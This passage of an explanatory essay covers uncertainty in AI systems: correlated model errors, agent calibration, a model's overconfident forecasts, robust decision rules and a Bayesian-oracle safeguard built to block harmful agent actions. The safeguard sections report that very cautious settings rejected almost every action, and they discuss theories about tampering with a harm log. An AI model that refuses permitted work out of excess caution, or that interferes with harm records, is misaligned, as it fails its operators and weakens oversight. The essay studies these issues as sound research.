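which gives 2.2 for the nine judges and 1.7 for a panel of three. However many models join, the number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

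Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that groups with identical error rates and pairwise correlations (ρ) can still differ in how often every model fails at once. In the three-model example, vote accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 90% when the correlation is 0.39. Chen also ran 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Some of the 17 may reflect mistakes in the answer key, which would look the same as shared errors.

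Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes to read each model's judgement. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The small effect is explained by the formula, under which the same reduction in ρ, at error rates of 20%, lowers the chance of a shared error only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Cutting both error rates to 15% while keeping ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%.

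Some errors shared by two models can be identified without labels. An analyst presents a claim and its opposite separately to each model, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check misses a shared error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they might after learning the same misprint. A detector trained on known shared errors had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets and about 0.65 on new ones.

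### From single answers to whole runs

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching, running code and sending messages. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes the confidence in step t as c(a_t, h_(t−1)), where a_t is the action and h_(t−1) is everything that came before it. Each confidence score is therefore conditional on the earlier steps, including any mistakes in them.

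Calibration at every step does not determine how often whole runs succeed. Suppose that an agent takes ten steps per run, states 90% confidence at each and is right on 90% of steps. If errors are independent, 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of runs contain no error. If all the errors fall in a tenth of the runs, 90% of runs contain no error. If every run has exactly one error, none do. The step record is identical in all three cases. (Agents can also notice and repair a mistake, so a run with an error in it may still succeed.)

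Wrong assumptions tend to persist because later steps build on them. *Reliability Scales Inversely* reports that false statements snowball faster in bigger language models. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip for 03/04, and the agent assumes this means March 4 when the user may mean April 3. In nine later steps, the agent finds flights, compares prices and books a hotel. Each step is 99% likely to be right for the assumed date, and the agent never reconsiders the date.

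*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews ways to combine step scores into one score for the run. Some methods add up the uncertainty of every step, which amounts to multiplying probabilities. Others use the average, the least certain step or the last step. The table applies these rules to two versions of the example. In the first, the agent gives its reading of the date 90% confidence, and the reading is right 90% of the time. In the second, it gives 99% confidence, but the reading is right only half of the time.

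| Confidence in the run | Agent allows for the ambiguity | Agent overlooks the ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 99% | 99% |
| Average step | 98% | 99% |
| Least certain step | 90% | 99% |
| Product of all steps | 82% | 90% |
| Actual success rate | 82% | 46% |

Multiplying the steps' confidence scores gives the right answer in the first version, because each score is correct given the steps before it. No rule for combining the scores works in the second version, because they contain no sign of the problem.

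*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead learns a confidence for the run from features of the whole sequence of step confidences. Like the audit model that predicts a classifier's mistakes, this calibrator needs completed runs with known outcomes. Unless its features record the date format, it can't learn that bookings with numeric dates often fail. The target in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* is for uncertainty to be lower, on average, for successful runs than for failed ones. This target concerns ranking, so a system can meet it even if its probabilities are far too high.

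### A forecast for an entire research task

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test of a model's stated confidence. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. Parallel copies of the model then worked on the conjectures for almost three weeks with web search, computation and stored files. The researchers accepted only solutions with a computer-checked proof.

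They left out 13 of the 100 entries. Eight had already been solved, and five were badly stated. The model solved nine of the other 87, but its forecasts implied it would solve about 54.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351. Forecasting 10.3% for every conjecture, the share the model solved, would have scored better, at 0.093. But the forecasts did contain information, since a solved conjecture had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

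How the problems were selected probably explains part of the gap. When forecasts contain errors, picking the highest ones favours conjectures whose chances the model has overestimated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could pick its own most promising problems without this bias, because 70% of its 70% forecasts would still come true. The test also provides no evidence about forecasts below 50%.

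Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly reported confidence as if a plausible reduction were a full proof. For the conjecture with the 90% forecast, the model reduced the problem to a set of inequalities but could not prove them, and that one missing step made the run fail, however sound the others were.

A mathematician could replace each stated probability with the share of problems solved in its row. But the record is small. Three of the eight problems forecast at 80–89% were solved, so the true rate for such forecasts could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 69%. The record also covers only one model in one field, so the next release would need a new record.

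## Deciding and reporting when the model may be wrong

Even a well-calibrated probability still has to be turned into an action. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a flooded path. If it drives on and gets through, its operator gains 1. If the water ruins it, the operator loses 20. Turning back is worth 0. With a risk of ruin p, driving on has an expected value of

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 = 1 − 21p

which is positive if p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. The robot's model puts the risk at 2%, so driving on is worth 0.58 if the model is right.

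### One decision under several rules

An operator who doubts the model can reserve some probability for the model being wrong. Suppose the robot's risk of ruin if it drives on is 2% if the model is right and 50% if it is wrong. With a 5% reserve, the total risk is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%, and driving on is barely worthwhile. With a 10% reserve, the risk is 6.8% and the robot should turn back. The choice changes at a reserve of about 5.8%, and few operators could estimate the reserve that precisely.

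An operator unwilling to name a single probability can use a set of probabilities, called a credal set. Here it contains every risk from 1% to 8%. The maxmin rule picks the action whose lowest expected value over the set is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. Driving on has its lowest expected value, −0.68, at a risk of 8%, so the robot turns back.

Maxmin still assumes that the right model is in the set. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop that assumption. They call the models that someone has a substantive reason to believe "structured", and also consider every other probability distribution, with a penalty that grows with its distance from the structured models. The value of an action is

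V = min over p of { E_p[u] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }

where u is the payoff, Q is the set of structured models and R is relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This form comes from Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent. A small λ makes distant alternatives cheap, so it expresses more fear of misspecification. An infinite λ brings back maxmin.

If the 2% model is the only structured one and λ is 20, the minimum is at a risk of 5.5%. Driving on is worth −0.16 at that risk, and the penalty adds 0.43, for a total of 0.27. The choice changes when λ falls below about 13.

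| Rule | Value of driving on | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the model | 0.58 | Drive on |
| 5% reserve | 0.08 | Drive on |
| 10% reserve | −0.43 | Turn back |
| Maxmin, 1% to 8% | −0.68 | Turn back |
| Penalty, λ = 20 | 0.27 | Drive on |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | −0.34 | Turn back |

The penalty can also reverse a maxmin decision. If the range were only 1% to 4%, the maxmin value of driving on would be 0.16. With the penalty at λ = 20, it falls to −0.43, because the operator also allows for risks somewhat above 4%.

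However, relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event the structured model rules out. If every structured model assigns zero probability to water ruining the robot, no finite λ will make the operator cautious. The reserve still works, because its 50% does not come from the models. It is therefore better for handling unconceived possibilities, although the 50% is often a guess.

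### Is the worst case too cautious?

The usual objection to maxmin is that one model can decide everything. If twenty models put the risk at 2% and one puts it at 8%, the robot turns back just as it would if all of them said 8%. If the set runs from 0 to 1, it never crosses a puddle again. Over 1,000 crossings with a true risk of 2%, this caution costs the operator 580. (If the true risk is 8%, an operator who always drives on loses 680.)

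Restricting the set to models that fit the data reasonably well helps, but whoever sets the threshold may then be making the decision.

Turning back can also have a bad worst case. If the parcel contains medicine and failing to deliver it has a value of −1, the worst-case value of driving on is higher, at −0.68, so a robot using maxmin drives on. Maxmin therefore favours inaction only where inaction is safe. For a car at highway speed, neither braking nor carrying on is a safe default.

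### Information that makes the range wider

A stranger objection is that learning something can make a set of probabilities less precise. Suppose engineers give the robot a new sensor with three possible readings, each appearing a third of the time. The overall risk is exactly 2%, but nobody knows how the readings relate to danger. All the danger might occur with any one reading, so after each reading the risk could be anywhere from 0 to 6%. At 6%, driving on is worth −0.26. Under maxmin, the robot would therefore drive on if it did not look at the sensor, but turn back after any reading if it did.

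Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, call this dilation, meaning that the bounds on an event's probability widen whichever outcome is observed. Dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision, as Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. Here the operator would pay up to 0.58 per crossing to keep the sensor switched off.

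One reply is that the wider range accurately describes the evidence. Dilation occurs only if the readings might be linked to the danger. If the engineers knew the readings were unrelated to the danger, the risk would stay at 2%.

That explains the wide range but does not recover the lost 0.58. The operator can recover it by choosing a plan before the robot takes a reading. Driving on after every reading carries a total risk of 2%, however the danger is distributed, so this plan is worth 0.58 even in the worst case. In the worst case, driving on after only two of the readings is worth 0.25, and driving on after only one is worth −0.09. But the robot must keep to the plan after it takes a reading, even though reapplying maxmin at that point would favour turning back.

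### Cautious estimates from a Bayesian posterior

Some AI safety researchers want a separate safeguard to block an agent's dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a safeguard that has several competing theories, one of which is right. The average of their harm estimates is too low if the right theory is among a minority that predict more harm. The safeguard therefore uses the highest harm estimate from any theory that is still plausible.

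It ranks theories by posterior probability and treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. Suppose the robot has three theories: the flood is an ordinary puddle (92% probable, 1% risk of ruin), the path has eroded (7% probable, 8% risk), or there is an open drain under the water (1% probable, 50% risk). The average risk is again about 2%.

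| α | Theories kept | Highest risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Puddle | 1% | Drive on |
| 0.05 | Puddle, erosion | 8% | Turn back |
| 0.004 | All three | 50% | Turn back |

Bengio and colleagues prove that, even if the data are not independent, the plausible set contains the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. For a 95% guarantee when the true theory has a prior of 10%, α must be below 0.005. With α that low, the robot would act on the theory that the drain is open.

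In the paper's experiment, an agent chose among ten options, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. With α near 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α near 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a safeguard that used the posterior average. The paper lists limits on overcaution as an open problem.

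The guarantee also requires the true theory to have a non-zero prior. If a live cable lies in the water and no theory includes cables, the plausible set cannot contain the true theory. As it did with the straight lines, the posterior may settle on a theory that predicts ordinary puddles well but is badly wrong about the dangerous ones.

The record of harm may also be faulty. The theories "the robot was ruined" and "the log records that the robot was ruined" make identical predictions until the log fails, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. If α is small enough, the safeguard keeps both theories. It can then reject an action that would interfere with the log, provided that the first theory counts such interference as harm.

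In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the safeguard into a larger design from the research organisation LawZero. A predictor estimates the posterior probability that an action will cause harm. The system withholds its output if the log-odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a set amount. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to cause harm. The theorem measures safety against the posterior, not the world. They acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken under misspecification, and that their theorems do not settle whether it captures the relevant hazards.

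### Agents whose hypotheses leave out the truth

Infra-Bayesianism assumes that no agent can include the true theory of its world among its hypotheses. Gelb (2025) argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that the world contains the agent and other things at least as complex, so the agent cannot hold an exact description of the world.

In one of Gelb's examples, an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias. The coin actually gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After h heads in n tosses, the agent predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). At the end of each long run, however much data it has seen, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear in the next run.

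An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the world, such as "every other toss is tails", and allows anything in the rest. It is a set of distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, found that such sets are not enough, because an agent that updates each distribution in the usual way can abandon a good plan halfway through. This is the same problem that the robot had with its sensor.

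They solve this by pairing each distribution with the value that the plan would have produced if the agent had observed something else. For the robot, that is the value of driving on after the other two readings.

| Choice after the reading | All danger at this reading | All danger at the others | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Turn back | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

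With the extra term, the robot still prefers to drive on, as it did before it looked.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for very small problems. In the main test, an agent repeatedly chose between two options, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the second option also occasionally lost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and instead prepared for the worse case. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the actual world.

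| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution led to high regret in the mostly safe worlds. The regret figures imply that each run had 100 choices and that the infra-Bayesian agent typically picked the worse option in 99 of them.

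This test is weak evidence about missing hypotheses, because every agent's list included the risky world. If the lists had left it out, both kinds of agent could have triggered the trap. The Bayesian agent failed because it gave the risky world far too low a prior. Judging by the figures, the trap had a 1% chance of going off at each choice. A Bayesian agent that gave the risky world a probability above about 4% would therefore have avoided the trap once it knew which option had the higher reward, so reserving a modest probability for that world would have worked as well.

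Theorists have stronger results on learning. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies repeated choices in which each option has a fixed but unknown credal set, and an adversary can pick any distribution from that set in each round. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one class of these problems. The algorithm's total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The paper also proves that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

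The guarantee requires one of the agent's partial descriptions to be true, but it doesn't require a complete true theory. It also sets a low standard, because it measures regret against the worst case that the true description allows. If that description is "the risk is between 1% and 8%", a robot that always turns back has no regret, even if the risk is 2% every time and it could have gained 0.58 per crossing.

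### When a person should decide

The robot could also ask a remote operator. Suppose each request carries a penalty of 0.1 and the operator approves 90% of the safe crossings. With the 10% reserve, the total risk is 6.8%, of which 1.8 points come from dangers the model represents and 5 points from the model being wrong.

If the operator stops 90% of all dangerous crossings, asking is worth 0.60, much better than turning back. If the operator stops 90% of the dangers that the model represents but none of the others, asking is worth −0.30 and the robot should turn back without asking. Asking is worthwhile only if the operator stops at least 30% of the dangers that the model misses.

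A handover therefore helps most if the person has information or experience that the model lacks. The robot should send its camera image as well as its summary, because a summary such as "shallow water, 2% risk" omits anything the model doesn't represent. People can also misjudge dangers that the software has recognised, as the remote worker did with the school bus in Austin. Operators should estimate reviewers' error rates from cases with known outcomes, as they would for a model.

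### What to tell the person who decides

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested what information helps people use a fallible AI system. They asked 272 people to judge from personal details whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. One group had no AI help. The other groups saw the predictions of a model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases, and three of those groups also saw additional information.

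| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the model's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Anyone who simply copied the model would have scored 80%, slightly more than the groups that saw only its prediction or its overall accuracy.

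The researchers trained a decision tree as an audit model to sort people into groups of similar people. Participants saw how often the original model had been right within the relevant group.

The researchers had chosen the model's eight errors so that the extra information gave a useful warning on four and false reassurance on the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, both successful groups followed the model less often on the first four errors but more often on the others, so better information about reliability made people more vulnerable to confident errors. The group that saw accuracy on similar people followed the confident errors slightly less often than the group that saw confidence, but the difference was not significant.

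*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later account for physicians, describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original study's results do not support that. Its participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, so it provides little evidence about how doctors would behave.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that plain descriptions of where an AI system fails made people working with the system more accurate in two of three tasks. The gain came mostly from people relying on the system more where it was accurate, and partly from their correcting its failures. In the third task, people already noticed the errors without the descriptions.

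### A report that a reviewer can check

Some organisations that face similar problems report doubt about a model separately from the probabilities it produces. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses two scales. Its likelihood scale assigns words to probabilities, so "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. An engineer could report that ruin is "very unlikely (low confidence)", which is more informative than 2% alone. But no formula converts low confidence into a number, so readers cannot use it to work out whether the robot should drive on.

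ISO 21448, a 2022 safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Having a category for unknown hazards makes it easy to see when a developer has left it blank, though it does not identify the hazards themselves.

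A report for an AI system can combine the two ideas by giving each source of uncertainty its own line. Trivedi and Nord argue that an uncertainty figure should come with the quantity it describes, the assumptions that make it valid and the decision it is meant to support. Most of the sources come from Jiménez and colleagues: limited data, training variability, approximation error, bias from training, and a change between training and use. The table shows an invented report on the robot.

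| Source | Estimate | Evidence | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ruin if the model is right | 2% | 40 losses in 2,000 crossings with forecasts near 2% | Paths where robots turned back |
| Limited data | 1.5% to 2.6% | Refits on resampled data | Errors that all refits share |
| Training variability | 1.8% to 2.2% | Ten runs with different random seeds | Errors that all runs share |
| Model's form and training bias | 1% to 8% | Rival models, including one with eroded paths | Mechanisms in none of the models |
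| Changed conditions | No alarm | Monitoring of 3,000 crossings since the last release | Rare harms, and paths where robots turned back |
| Unlisted dangers | 5% chance that the model is wrong, 50% risk of ruin if it is | Structural faults in 1 of 20 past releases; the 50% is a judgement | Whether the next release will resemble past ones |
| Decision | 4.4% total risk, so drive on | Gain of 1, loss of 20 | Harm to anyone other than the operator |

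The lines overlap, so a reader should not add them up. For example, an eroded path could count under either the model's form or changed conditions.

A reviewer can trace the decision to its weakest figure, the estimated 5% chance that the model is wrong. The robot should turn back if that chance exceeds 5.8%, and the estimate comes from one fault in 20 releases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. The guessed 50% risk of ruin under a wrong model matters too, since the robot should also turn back if that risk is above about 57%. More crossings of ordinary puddles would reduce the uncertainty from limited data but would hardly change either figure. The reviewer could instead ask for tests on unusual paths, or have the robot consult someone who knows the local drains.
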